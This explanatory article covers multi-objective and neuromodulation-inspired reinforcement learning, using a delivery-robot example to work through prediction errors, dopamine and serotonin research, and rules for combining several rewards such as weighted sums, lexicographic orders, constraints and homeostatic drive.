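# Multi-signal learning: training AI agents with several rewards or modulatory signals

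## What does it mean to train an agent with several signals?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numbers that score the results of its actions. The program usually gets one such number at a time, called the reward. In multi-signal learning, it gets more than one signal. These can be separate rewards for separate goals, signals that adjust how the program learns or chooses actions, or both.

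### Learning from one reward

A robot that delivers parcels in an office building, for example, must bring them to the right desks, keep its battery charged and avoid people. The program that controls the robot is the agent. By convention, everything the program cannot change at will is part of its environment, including the robot's motors and battery.

At each step the agent starts from a state, which describes its situation, such as where the robot is, how much charge remains, which parcels are on board and who is nearby. Real sensors capture only part of this. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, handles the general case with an internal state that the agent updates after every observation, and notes that a common simplification is to assume the observation reveals the whole state. The agent then picks an action, such as driving forward, waiting or heading for the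 charger, using a rule called the policy. A policy may involve chance. For example, in the corridor with a half-full battery, the robot might drive forward with probability 0.9 and wait with probability 0.1.

The agent receives a reward after it acts. The robot's designers might award 10 points for each parcel that reaches its desk and deduct points for using charge or passing too close to someone. These numbers define the job, and the agent's objective is to maximize their total over time. The total matters because a trip to the charger earns nothing on the way, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would never go there.

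Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a 10-point delivery ten steps away counts for about 3.5 points now. A γ closer to 1 gives distant rewards more weight, but *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer and Doya, 2003) gives several reasons not to set it too high: a robot has to recharge before its battery runs out, distant predictions are unreliable in a changing world, and values become harder to learn. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a course text from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, suggests γ = 1 − 1/n when the goal is about n steps away, which gives 0.99 for a trip of a hundred steps.

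The value of a state is the discounted total of reward that the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy:

V(state) = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Rewards arrive from the environment. Values the agent has to estimate, and a large part of learning consists in improving those estimates. The tool for doing so is the prediction error, in full the temporal-difference error:

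δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

V(state) is the old estimate. The other two terms together make a better-informed one, because they contain a reward that the agent has actually received. *Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes* (2022) describes δ as a measure of the agent's surprise. The agent then corrects the old estimate by a fraction of the error, and that fraction is the learning rate α (alpha):

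V(state) ← V(state) + αδ

Suppose the robot drives from the corridor to the lift. Its current value estimates are 5 for the corridor and 10 for the lift, which is close to most desks. The move earns a reward of −3, made up of −1 for using charge and −2 for squeezing past someone. With γ = 0.9, the prediction error is −3 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 1. With α = 0.1, the estimate for the corridor rises from 5 to 5.1. The robot can learn from this single step, before any parcel has reached a desk, because it uses its estimate for the lift in place of the rewards still to come.

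Many agents also use δ to adjust the policy directly, so a positive error makes the action that led to it more likely next time. A robot trained this way would now be slightly more likely to squeeze past people.

### From one reward to a list

The designers could respond by increasing the penalty for near misses. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the common workflow, in which engineers combine everything they care about into one reward, train the agent, watch what it does, and revise the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. The engineers have to decide how many parcels' worth of reward to deduct for a near miss before they know what behaviour that penalty will produce.

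The alternative is to leave the numbers apart. The reward becomes a vector, which is simply a list with one entry, or channel, for each goal. The values become a list too, and so does the prediction error. For channel i,

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next state) − Vᵢ(state)

Here is the same move from the corridor to the lift with three channels.

| Channel | Reward | Corridor value before | Lift value | Prediction error | Corridor value after |
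|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 0 | 8 | 12 | 2.8 | 8.28 |
| Battery | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0.1 | −1.99 |
| People | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1.9 | −1.19 |
| Sum | −3 | 5 | 10 | 1.0 | 5.10 |

The bottom row is the same as the single-reward calculation, and this holds in general as long as the weights on the channels stay constant. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024), which models how animals pursue food and water according to need, uses this list of errors and proves that, under that condition, the separate values add up to the value an ordinary learner would compute. Splitting the reward therefore does not by itself make an agent behave differently, but it does preserve information. The agent with three channels has the error of −1.9 for people, whereas the single-reward agent has only the total, 1.0, and cannot recover the parts from it.

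The list also makes policies harder to compare. With one reward, either one of two policies has a higher value or they tie. With several, as Hayes and colleagues point out, policies are only partly ordered. For example, a hasty policy might score 40 on parcels and −12 on people, while a careful one scores 30 and −3. Neither is better on both channels, so choosing between them requires a further rule, the simplest of which is a weighted sum.

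### What is good, and how to learn

So far every signal has been a reward, and rewards define what counts as good. A modulatory signal changes how the agent learns or chooses without changing its goals.

If the office moves all its desks over a weekend, parcels matter as much as before, but the robot's old estimates are now wrong, and it would benefit from learning faster for a while. As OIST explains, a learning rate of α averages over roughly the last 1/α experiences, so raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 shortens the robot's memory from about ten experiences to about two. Keeping the rate high permanently would make the estimates oscillate. The robot could use a signal that raises the rate after the move and lowers it again once the new layout is familiar.

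The same goes for how randomly the agent acts. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate never finds out whether its other estimates are wrong. A common remedy, the softmax rule, makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's estimated value in the current state and β (beta) sets how strictly the agent follows its estimates. Suppose the robot estimates the value of driving forward at 5 and the value of a detour at 4. It drives forward 73 percent of the time with β = 1, 95 percent with β = 3, and 52 percent with β = 0.1. On the Monday after the move, a lower β would make the robot explore more.

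In *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024) built an agent that sets its own α and β from estimates of its uncertainty. They modelled these two signals on neuromodulators, chemicals that act widely in the brain and change how neurons respond and learn. Dopamine, the best-known neuromodulator, corresponds most closely to the prediction error.

The two families can overlap. Schweighofer and Doya list the discount factor γ alongside α and β as a setting to adjust during learning, but changing γ can also change which policy is best. Suppose the robot must choose between an ordinary parcel worth 10 points, two steps away, and an urgent one worth 20, eight steps away. With γ = 0.9, the urgent parcel is worth slightly more (8.6 against 8.1). With γ = 0.5, the ordinary parcel is worth more than thirty times as much as the urgent one. A signal that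 adjusts γ therefore changes the agent's goals as well as its learning. It is safer to classify a signal by what it does in the equations than by a name borrowed from biology.

### Where the signals enter

Several signals can enter the robot's program at four places: the reward, the value estimates, the choice of action and the learning rule.

Rewards often have several parts. The essay *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* starts from the expectation that reward functions will usually be sums of meaningfully different parts, and the robot's loss of 3 points was already such a sum. If the program adds the parts together immediately, the agent learns as it would from any single reward. The agent can use the individual parts only if they remain available separately after the addition.

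The signals can stay separate in the value estimates. *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (2017) defines a separate action-value function for each objective, so each objective has its own best action. When the robot is in the corridor with a low battery and a crowd ahead, the parcel estimates might be highest for driving forward, the battery estimates for going to the charger, and the people estimates for waiting.

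The robot can still do only one thing at a time, so its signals must be combined to choose an action. According to *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent can in most cases convert each action's list of values into one number and take the action with the highest number. The conversion can also be applied earlier, to the reward, and the timing matters for any rule more complicated than a weighted sum. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, an AI safety essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, lists as an open question whether to apply such a rule to the reward at each step or to the values. Modulatory signals can also act when the agent chooses an action, as does the β of the softmax rule, which works on estimates the agent has already formed.

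Finally, a signal can enter through the learning rule, most simply by multiplying the prediction error by a gain. With a gain of 4, the robot's estimate for the corridor would have risen from 5 to 5.4 instead of 5.1. In this simple update, quadrupling the error has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate.

A signal that acts only through the learning rule cannot change an agent's behaviour after training ends. *Mood Manifolds*, by Fumarola and Ruan, describes an agent whose caution an operator can adjust after training, so that a household robot, for example, could move quickly through an empty room and slowly near a child. The design draws on both families. It computes separate prediction errors for reward and hazard cost, and has three settings: a weight on reward, a weight on hazard cost, and the randomness of choice. The policy network receives these settings as input, so changing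 them changes the agent's behaviour while the network stays frozen. For comparison, Fumarola and Ruan trained agents in which the settings only scaled the learning signals. Changing the settings after training had no effect on those agents, because their frozen networks did not receive the settings as input.

In another version of *Mood Manifolds*, Fumarola and Ruan instead put the three numbers entirely outside the network, as a gain on the prediction error, a bonus for varied actions and a penalty for danger. They describe switching behaviour as no harder than overwriting them. But they trained a fresh agent for each of the 36 combinations they tested, so their results show that the numbers shape what an agent learns, not that a trained agent can switch. The danger penalty is named after serotonin, another neuromodulator, but the program subtracts it from the reward, so it is a weight on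 a reward channel.

### One umbrella, several literatures

"Multi-signal learning" is an umbrella name for work that appears under several other names. Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with vector rewards and the trade-offs among them. For example, *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) proves that learning to serve every weighting of a known list of rewards increases the number of samples needed by only a logarithmic factor in the length of the list. Modular reinforcement learning gives each reward its own learner inside the agent. Work labelled "homeostatic" treats some goals as levels to maintain, such as keeping a battery between a third and four-fifths full, and *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay on control in the brain, describes how the importance of such goals rises and falls with bodily need. Most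 of the modulatory signals come from neuromodulation-inspired reinforcement learning. These literatures overlap a good deal. For example, the model of Millidge and colleagues uses multi-objective mathematics, sets its weights homeostatically, and is meant to explain dopamine.

People who train agents with several signals hope to make them more flexible, faster to learn and safer. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) expect an agent that has learned about every signal to adapt almost immediately when its goals change. Lee and colleagues hope modulatory signals will help agents adapt quickly to new surroundings without hand-tuning for each one. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert favor multiple objectives because each can serve as a safety check on the pursuit of the others.

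## What do the brain's neuromodulators do, and how far does the comparison hold?

Researchers who build modulatory signals into agents usually name them after four brain chemicals: dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine. The neurons that make these chemicals sit in a few small clusters deep in the brain, but their fibres reach almost everywhere. This anatomy suggested that each chemical might broadcast one number to the whole brain, much as a program has one learning rate. The evidence for this idea is strongest for dopamine.

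### Dopamine and the prediction error

*Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* recounts the classic 1997 experiment, in which Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in the midbrains of macaque monkeys that received juice, sometimes after a visual cue. The results match the prediction error δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state) in each case. Suppose a squirt of juice is worth 1 and γ is 1, so there is no discounting.

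- Juice arrives when the monkey expects nothing. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the neurons fire a burst.
- The monkey has learned that the cue precedes juice, and the cue appears. There is no reward yet, but the expected total jumps from 0 to 1, so the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The burst now comes at the cue.
- The juice follows as expected. The error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the neurons do not react.
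- The juice fails to come. The error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and firing drops below its usual rate.

The third case counts against the simpler idea that dopamine neurons register reward or pleasure itself, because the same juice that once produced a burst no longer does. It also fits an older finding about animal learning. As *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* explains, an animal learns about a cue only if the reward that follows it is unexpected.

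Later work in mice has traced part of the calculation to a specific circuit. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes experiments that stimulated neurons in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine and helps select actions. These neurons connect back to the dopamine neurons. A long train of pulses, which imitates a constant value, left dopamine activity below its baseline, and faster pulses pushed it lower. The equation predicts both results, because with no reward and a constant V, the error is γV − V, which is negative whenever γ is below 1 and grows more negative as V rises. In this circuit, the discount factor depends on the balance between a positive and a negative phase in the dopamine neurons' response.

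### Doya's proposal

If dopamine carries δ, the other three chemicals might carry the other quantities in the equations. The computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed this in a short abstract, *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* (1999), and developed it in a 2002 paper. Doya observed that most learning robots worked only in the laboratory because a human expert had to tune their settings by trial and error, whereas even very primitive animals adjust to new surroundings without help. He suggested that neuromodulators do this tuning in animals.

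The proposal is easiest to see in Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value Q for each action in each state:

δ = r + γ max Q(next state, any action) − Q(state, action)

Q(state, action) ← Q(state, action) + αδ

The softmax rule then turns the values into choices:

P(action) = e^(βQ(state, action)) / sum of e^(βQ(state, b)) over all available actions b

| Quantity | Proposed chemical | Effect of a higher value |
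|---|---|---|
| δ, prediction error | Dopamine | The action just taken gains value |
| γ, discount factor | Serotonin | Distant rewards count for more |
| β, strictness of choice | Noradrenaline | The agent explores less |
| α, learning rate | Acetylcholine | Recent experience outweighs older experience |

The scheme is attractive because experiments can prove it wrong. If it is right, a drug that acts on one chemical should change one aspect of behaviour, and the activity of one type of neuron should track one quantity.

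### Who sets the learning rate?

Cook, Swart and colleagues (2019), in *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, tested whether methylphenidate alters people's ability to learn faster when the world is changing than when it is stable. Methylphenidate is widely prescribed for attention disorders. It blocks the transporters that clear away dopamine and noradrenaline, so it strengthens the action of both. They compared it with a placebo in 102 participants. The probability of reward stayed constant in the stable phases of the task and changed every 10 to 30 trials in the volatile phases.

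Compared with placebo, the drug raised participants' learning rates in the volatile phases relative to the stable ones. The effect was significant when participants learned from their own results, but not for values they had to infer.

This supports Doya's general idea that neuromodulators adjust the settings of learning, but not his specific assignment of α to acetylcholine, because methylphenidate targets dopamine and noradrenaline. The result also can't separate the effects of those two.

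In another task with 102 healthy volunteers, methylphenidate improved performance in people with high working memory by lowering their effective learning rate (*Effects of methylphenidate on reinforcement learning depend on working memory capacity*). The two results are compatible if the drug helps some people choose a suitable learning rate, whether higher or lower. Kirschner, Molla and colleagues (2025) likewise found that methamphetamine's effect on learning rates varied with how well people performed without it (*Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*).

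Angela Yu and Peter Dayan proposed a rival theory in 2005, in which acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, instead of each setting a parameter. For the delivery robot, a lift that is out of service one day in five is a source of expected uncertainty, so one more breakdown should barely change the robot's estimates. The weekend desk move, which called for faster learning, is a source of unexpected uncertainty. In this theory, both chemicals affect the learning rate.

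OIST describes two modes of firing in the neurons that release noradrenaline. Researchers have associated short bursts with selecting the best-known response, and a sustained high level of firing with trying alternatives. A model that represents noradrenaline as a single number leaves out this timing, which may determine whether β should go up or down.

### Serotonin, patience and value

Doya's group tested the serotonin hypothesis in rats and found that serotonin neurons fired more while the animals waited for food or water. Several laboratories then used optogenetics, a method that makes chosen neurons respond to light, and found that activating serotonin neurons made animals more willing to wait for delayed rewards, as a higher γ would make an agent.

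But OIST also lists findings that suggest other roles for serotonin. Serotonin neurons play a part in switching choices when the better option becomes the worse one. A model by Grossman and colleagues (2021) links these neurons to the learning rate through a running record of recent prediction errors.

Harkin, Grossman and colleagues (2025), in *A prospective code for value in the serotonin system*, propose that serotonin activity closely follows yet another quantity, the value V, which is the reward an animal expects in the future. A reviewer of a follow-up paper, *Extracting Value Coding Features from Individual Serotonin Neurons*, summarised the code as roughly a compressed version of value plus its rate of change. According to the University of Ottawa, where much of the team works, the theory explains why both rewards and punishments excite serotonin neurons, and why surprising rewards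 excite them more. It could also explain some results of the waiting experiments. If stimulation makes an animal expect a larger reward, the animal has more reason to wait even though its discount factor has not changed.

Other work treats serotonin as dopamine's opponent. In *Opponent control of reinforcement by striatal dopamine and serotonin*, Cardozo Pinto, Pomrenze and colleagues (2025) manipulated both systems in the same mice. Damping the dopamine neurons and stimulating the serotonin neurons together prevented the mice from learning a conditioning task, while either change alone only weakened learning. In a control experiment described in The Transmitter's *Dopamine gas pedal and serotonin brake team up to accelerate learning*, the double manipulation also made the mice drink less of the sugar water that served as the reward. Serotonin may therefore oppose the learning signal δ directly,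 or it may make the reward r less attractive, which would reduce δ indirectly.

A 2026 follow-up found a possible mechanism. Harvard MCB's *Study Reveals Neural Circuit Behind the Brain’s Dopamine–Serotonin “Gas–Brake” System for Reward* explains that one major type of striatal neuron has inhibitory receptors for dopamine and excitatory receptors for serotonin, so the two chemicals have opposite effects on the same cell. When the team reduced one of the serotonin receptors on these neurons, cocaine became more rewarding to the mice. The brain has fourteen types of serotonin receptor and five types of dopamine receptor, so a rise in serotonin is unlikely to have the same effect everywhere.

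### Dopamine neurons do not all carry the same error

Even the best-supported part of Doya's scheme has needed revision. If dopamine broadcasts a single δ, all dopamine neurons should respond alike, apart from noise. But Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found that these neurons differ in how steeply they discount future rewards.

Masset and colleagues trained eight mice with four odours, each followed by a drop of water after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). If a neuron's burst reflects discounted value, it should shrink by a constant factor for each second of delay. This exponential curve fitted the 50 neurons in the analysis better than the main alternative, but each neuron had its own factor. The average was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Water 3.75 seconds away therefore keeps about 2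 percent of its value for a neuron one standard deviation below the average, and about 38 percent for a neuron one standard deviation above it.

The differences in discount factor seem to be properties of the neurons themselves. Masset and colleagues also recorded 43 of the neurons in a second task, in which the mice moved through a virtual corridor towards a reward, and the neurons' discount factors in the two tasks correlated at 0.45. But the discount factors did not correlate with how eagerly the mice licked in anticipation, so the recordings do not show how the brain combines these neurons' time horizons to produce behaviour.

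An agent that estimates value with several discount factors keeps information that it would lose with only one. With a single factor of γ = 0.8 per second, a reward of 4 in two seconds and a reward of 6.25 in four seconds both have a present value of 2.56, so the agent cannot tell them apart. A second estimate with γ = 0.5 gives 1 for the first reward and 0.39 for the second. The ratio between the two estimates for the same reward depends only on the delay, so the agent can work out when the reward is due, and then how large it is.

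If each dopamine neuron has its own γ, serotonin might affect which neurons have the most influence in a given situation, rather than controlling γ directly as it could if γ were one global setting. Masset and colleagues leave serotonin's role open.

*Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that, in rats, dopamine signals operate on longer time scales in the lower part of the striatum and on shorter ones towards its upper, outer part. In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) argue that dopamine neurons represent a distribution of future rewards, whereas the standard algorithm learns only an average. Some neurons also respond selectively to food or to drink.

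One way to keep the original theory is to treat these varied responses as different prediction errors, each computed by the usual equation with different settings. Masset and colleagues explain at least some of the variety this way. The rat neurons in *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* are harder to explain because they do the opposite of Schultz's neurons, firing more when an expected reward fails to come and less when an unexpected one arrives. The size of the resulting dopamine increase correlated with how actively the rats moved on to seek the next reward. Other dopamine neurons respond to movement or to threats.

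### Several chemicals for one job, several jobs for one chemical

Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks*, review the biology for people who design such networks and conclude that assigning one function to each chemical is too simple. They say the idea appealed to researchers because early experiments tied each system to something broad such as arousal, modellers needed to keep their equations manageable, and a unified theory of each chemical was attractive in itself.

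In their account, several neuromodulators usually contribute to a single task, and they alter one another's release. Studying one chemical at a time can therefore miss some effects. In one experiment they cite, disrupting noradrenaline or acetylcholine alone had no effect on movement, memory or learning, but disrupting both had a profound effect. The systems also overlap anatomically, because neurons in the main source of noradrenaline also release dopamine into the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

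The converse problem, one chemical with several jobs, shows up clearly in a model by Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning*. It learns two scores for each action. G reflects the action's benefits and grows after positive prediction errors, while N reflects its costs and grows after negative ones. At the moment of choice, the model combines them:

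Act = β(1 + ρ)G − β(1 − ρ)N

Here ρ is the current dopamine level, which the model raises when rewards have been plentiful. With β = 1 and ρ = 0, a bold action with G = 3 and N = 2 and a cautious one with G = 1.5 and N = 0.5 both score 1. When dopamine is high (ρ = 0.5), the bold action scores 3.5 and the cautious one 2, so the agent prefers the bold one. When dopamine is low (ρ = −0.5), the bold action scores −1.5 and the cautious one 0, so the preference reverses. G and N stay the same throughout. In this model, dopamine first trains G and N as a prediction error, then changes how the agent uses them as a modulatory signal. The model also reproduces human data in which a drug that raises dopamine increases risky choices for gambles with potential gains.

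The chemicals are still not interchangeable. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, a meta-analysis of drug studies, found that the two alter specific and distinct parts of reinforcement learning, though the studies varied widely in method. Doya's parameters remain a useful list of things that a brain has to regulate somehow, but the proposal is weak where it assigns each parameter to a single chemical.

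### Different errors for different circuits

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain's learning systems, divides brief dopamine signals into three kinds according to what the brain learns from them.

The first is the familiar prediction error for overall reward, which suits circuits that make broad decisions, such as whether to go out in the rain. The second is a prediction error for a local reward that reaches only one circuit. In Byrnes's clearest example, a songbird listens to its own song, and dopamine signals about whether it sounded right go specifically to the circuits that control singing. The third is closer to a correction than to a reward, because it specifies a better action, while a reward indicates only how well an action turned out. After a blow to the head, for example, the brain can work out that it should have flinched a moment earlier and train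 the flinching circuit to do so.

The argument for local rewards is that they make learning less noisy. If a bird's singing and foraging circuits shared one error signal, a good meal could reinforce a wrong note. Such accidents would average out over enough repetitions, but the bird would learn more slowly.

Byrnes later said that practically everything the original essay claimed about neuroanatomy was at least partly wrong, that its diagrams of brain loops were poor, and that its explanation of where the "prediction" in prediction error comes from was strange. Byrnes still mostly stands by its reasons why a learner might benefit from corrections as well as rewards, and from more than one reward. The division is therefore better evidence about how one could design a learner than about how the brain is wired.

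### What a designer can infer

The recordings give designers good reason to take vector prediction errors seriously. Animals learn well with dopamine neurons that have different time horizons, so this variety is at least compatible with effective learning. Simulations provide better evidence on whether it helps machines. Masset and colleagues tested artificial agents on a 15-state track with one reward that varied in size and position. Agents with three discount factors (0.6, 0.9 and 0.99) could report when the reward was due regardless of its size, which agents with one factor could not do reliably.

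The biology gives no reason to use exactly four signals, or to expect a variable to behave like the chemical it is named after. "Serotonin" is a penalty for danger in Fumarola and Ruan's agent, but it would be a discount factor in a design based on Doya's work and an estimate of value in one based on Harkin and colleagues' work. These would be three different programs, and showing that one works would provide little evidence about the others.

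Animals also learn under different constraints from machines. Byrnes points out that an animal has to learn fast because a predator may kill it, whereas a program can lose a game and start again. Separate error signals for separate circuits may be worth the complexity for a bird that has one season to learn its song, but a program that can practise a million times in a simulator may reach the same skill with a single noisy reward.

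## How are several rewards turned into one choice?

To act on several rewards, an agent has to weigh them against each other. Suppose the designers of the delivery robot score each day from 0 to 10 on two channels, parcels delivered and the comfort of people in the corridors, and have three policies to choose from:

- Policy A rushes all day and scores (10, 0). Every parcel arrives, and everyone has to jump aside.
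- Policy B stays parked at the charger and scores (0, 10).
- Policy C drives slowly and scores (4, 4).

None of these policies beats another on both channels, so the designers need a utility function u, which turns a list of scores into a single number.

### Weighted sum

With V₁ for parcels, V₂ for comfort and positive weights that add up to 1, the weighted sum is

u = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

Policy A scores 10w₁, B scores 10w₂ and C always scores 4. At least one weight is 0.5 or more, so either A or B scores at least 5, and C never has the highest weighted sum.

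A small change in the weights can also change the behaviour abruptly. The robot stays parked at w₁ = 0.49 but rushes at w₁ = 0.51. Hayes and colleagues warn of a milder form of this problem in power production, where doubling the reward for output may not double the output.

A weighted sum suits goals that can be traded off at a fixed rate, as goods with known market prices can. It is also the easiest rule to learn with, because it works with any single-reward algorithm.

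### Lexicographic order

A lexicographic order ranks the channels by strict priority, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. The agent maximises V₁, then maximises V₂ among the policies that tie for the highest V₁. It picks A if parcels rank first and B if comfort does.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms for such rankings. In one of them, apart from occasional random exploration, the agent chooses an action like this:

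1. It finds the highest estimated value on the top channel and keeps every action within a small tolerance τ (tau) of it.
2. Among the actions that remain, it does the same for the next channel, and so on down the ranking.
3. It picks at random from whatever is left.

Without the tolerance, the lower channels would rarely affect the choice, because learned estimates are almost never exactly equal. Skalse and colleagues prove that the method finds the right policy in a finite environment if, among other conditions, τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions. Designers generally can't know that gap in advance. For other values of τ, the eventual loss on each of the top two channels is at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 10, so the guarantee is only useful when τ is very small.

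A strict ranking doesn't limit how much of the lower-ranked rewards an agent will give up. A robot that ranks comfort first will give up every parcel for the slightest gain in comfort. One remedy is to count the top channel only up to a threshold. If comfort above 4 earns nothing extra, B and C tie on comfort, and the robot chooses C because it delivers more parcels. Learning with such rules is difficult, though. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few earlier approaches to lexicographic tasks as heuristics that lack theoretical guarantees and could fail to reach the goal in practice.

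### When a large weight imitates a ranking

Designers can sometimes get the effect of a strict ranking from a weighted sum. Suppose task reward lies between 0 and 10, and any two outcomes that differ in safety differ by at least 1. Then the score

task + 11 × safety

always puts safety first. Losing one unit of safety costs 11 points, and the task can repay at most 10.

This works only when outcomes are certain. If an action has a 1 percent chance of losing one unit of safety, that risk lowers its expected score by 0.01 × 11 = 0.11 points, so the agent will take the risk for any task gain above 0.11. An agent that strictly ranked expected safety above task reward would refuse. To match that ranking, the weight would have to exceed 10/p, where p is the probability of the loss. This is 1,000 for a 1 percent risk and 1,000,000 for a risk of one in 100,000, so no single weight is large enough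 for every probability.

Very large weights also make learning sensitive to small errors. With a weight of 1,000 on safety, an error of 0.01 in the estimated safety changes the total by as much as the entire range of task rewards. Designers may not want a true ranking either, because almost every trip along a corridor carries some risk.

### Constraints

A constraint replaces the ranking with a limit:

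maximise V₁ subject to V₂ ≥ L

With L = 3, A falls short of the limit and B meets it but delivers nothing, so the agent picks C. Comfort above the limit doesn't count in the agent's choice, so the agent will give up any surplus to deliver more parcels.

Skalse and colleagues point out that a ranking and a constraint generally lead to different policies. Unlike a ranking, a constraint requires the designers to know in advance how much safety the environment allows, because no policy qualifies if they set L too high. However, a constraint lets them decide how much safety is enough.

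Many algorithms enforce a constraint with a weight that adjusts itself, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ (lambda). The agent maximises

V₁ + λ(V₂ − L)

while λ rises whenever V₂ is below the limit and falls, though never below zero, whenever V₂ is above it. Skalse and colleagues use the same device in another of their ranking algorithms, where it holds each higher channel near the level it has already reached while the agent improves the next one. The agent may be unsafe while λ is still adjusting. Their algorithms learn a policy that is safe in the end, but do not guarantee safety along the way.

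### Minimum and Tchebycheff distance

The minimum rule judges a policy by its worst channel:

u = min(V₁, V₂)

A and B each score 0 and C scores 4, so C wins. The rule suits cases where success on one channel can't make up for failure on another. It requires the channels to be on comparable scales, and it ignores everything except the worst score, so (4, 4) ties with (9, 4). If one channel stays at 0 whatever the agent does, all policies tie. Softer versions, some proposed as safety measures, give the higher-scoring channels some influence.

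The Tchebycheff distance keeps the focus on the worst channel but lets the designers express a preference. It starts from an ideal point z, which combines the best achievable score on each channel, and measures the largest weighted shortfall:

d = max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ)

The agent picks the policy with the smallest distance to the ideal point, which here is (10, 10). With equal weights, A and B are each at a distance of 5 and C is at 3, so the agent picks C. It still picks C if w₁ is anywhere between 0.375 and 0.625, and picks A or B outside that range. The agent often has to estimate the ideal point while it learns, and a wrong estimate shifts these boundaries.

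### Drive reduction

All of these rules treat more as better, or at least as no worse. Some quantities, such as body temperature, have a right level instead. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a rule for such quantities to explain how animals learn to meet their bodily needs. Each quantity hᵢ has a set-point hᵢ*, and the drive D measures how far the body as a whole is from its set-points:

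D = (sum over i of |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m are free parameters. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that it causes:

r = D before − D after

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) used n = 4 and m = 2 for an agent that had to keep four internal levels topped up in a grid world, so D is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the shortfalls. For two quantities with shortfalls of 4 and 1, D = √(256 + 1) ≈ 16.03.

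- One unit towards the first target leaves shortfalls of 3 and 1. D falls to √(81 + 1) ≈ 9.06, and the reward is about 7.0.
- One unit towards the second target leaves shortfalls of 4 and 0. D falls to √256 = 16, and the reward is about 0.03.

The agent therefore attends to its most urgent need without anyone adjusting a weight. The exponents produce this effect. With n = m = 1, D would be the sum of the shortfalls, and either unit would earn exactly 1.

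Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review several other properties of this reward, which the same numbers illustrate. Two units towards the first target give a reward of 11.9, less than twice the 7.0 for one unit, so the agent prefers one certain unit to an even chance of two or none. A second need reduces the reward for meeting the first. If the second shortfall is also 4, one unit towards the first target gives only 4.3. Overshooting is penalised, so when both quantities are on target, an extra unit of either gives a reward of −1.

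Keramati and Gutkin prove that a policy that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards also minimises the discounted sum of the drives, and vice versa. The proof requires a discount factor below 1. Without discounting, the rewards along any route add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so the route doesn't matter. An agent that lets its drive rise from 9 to 16 and then brings it back to 9 receives rewards of −7 and +7, which sum to zero. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is discounted to 6.3, so the detour yields a total of −0.7. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future.

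The rule can also make an agent act before any shortfall exists. Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment in which animals received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same, which kept its temperature closer to the set-point overall.

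The designers still have to supply the set-points and the exponents, and those numbers fix every trade-off between needs just as weights would.

### Average results or single episodes?

If the robot flips a coin each morning and follows A on heads and B on tails, it averages (5, 5) over many days, which is better than policy C on both channels. But no single day is balanced, because either people jump aside all day or no parcels arrive.

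Whether the coin flip beats C depends on when the designers apply the utility function. If G is the list of total rewards from one episode, here one day, and E stands for the average over many episodes, they can maximise either of two quantities:

- u(E[G]), the utility of the average result, which researchers call scalarised expected returns;
- E[u(G)], the average utility of single episodes, which they call expected scalarised returns.

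| Rule | Policy C | Coin flip, judged on average result | Coin flip, judged day by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Minimum | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Tchebycheff distance, equal weights (lower is better) | 3 | 2.5 | 5 |
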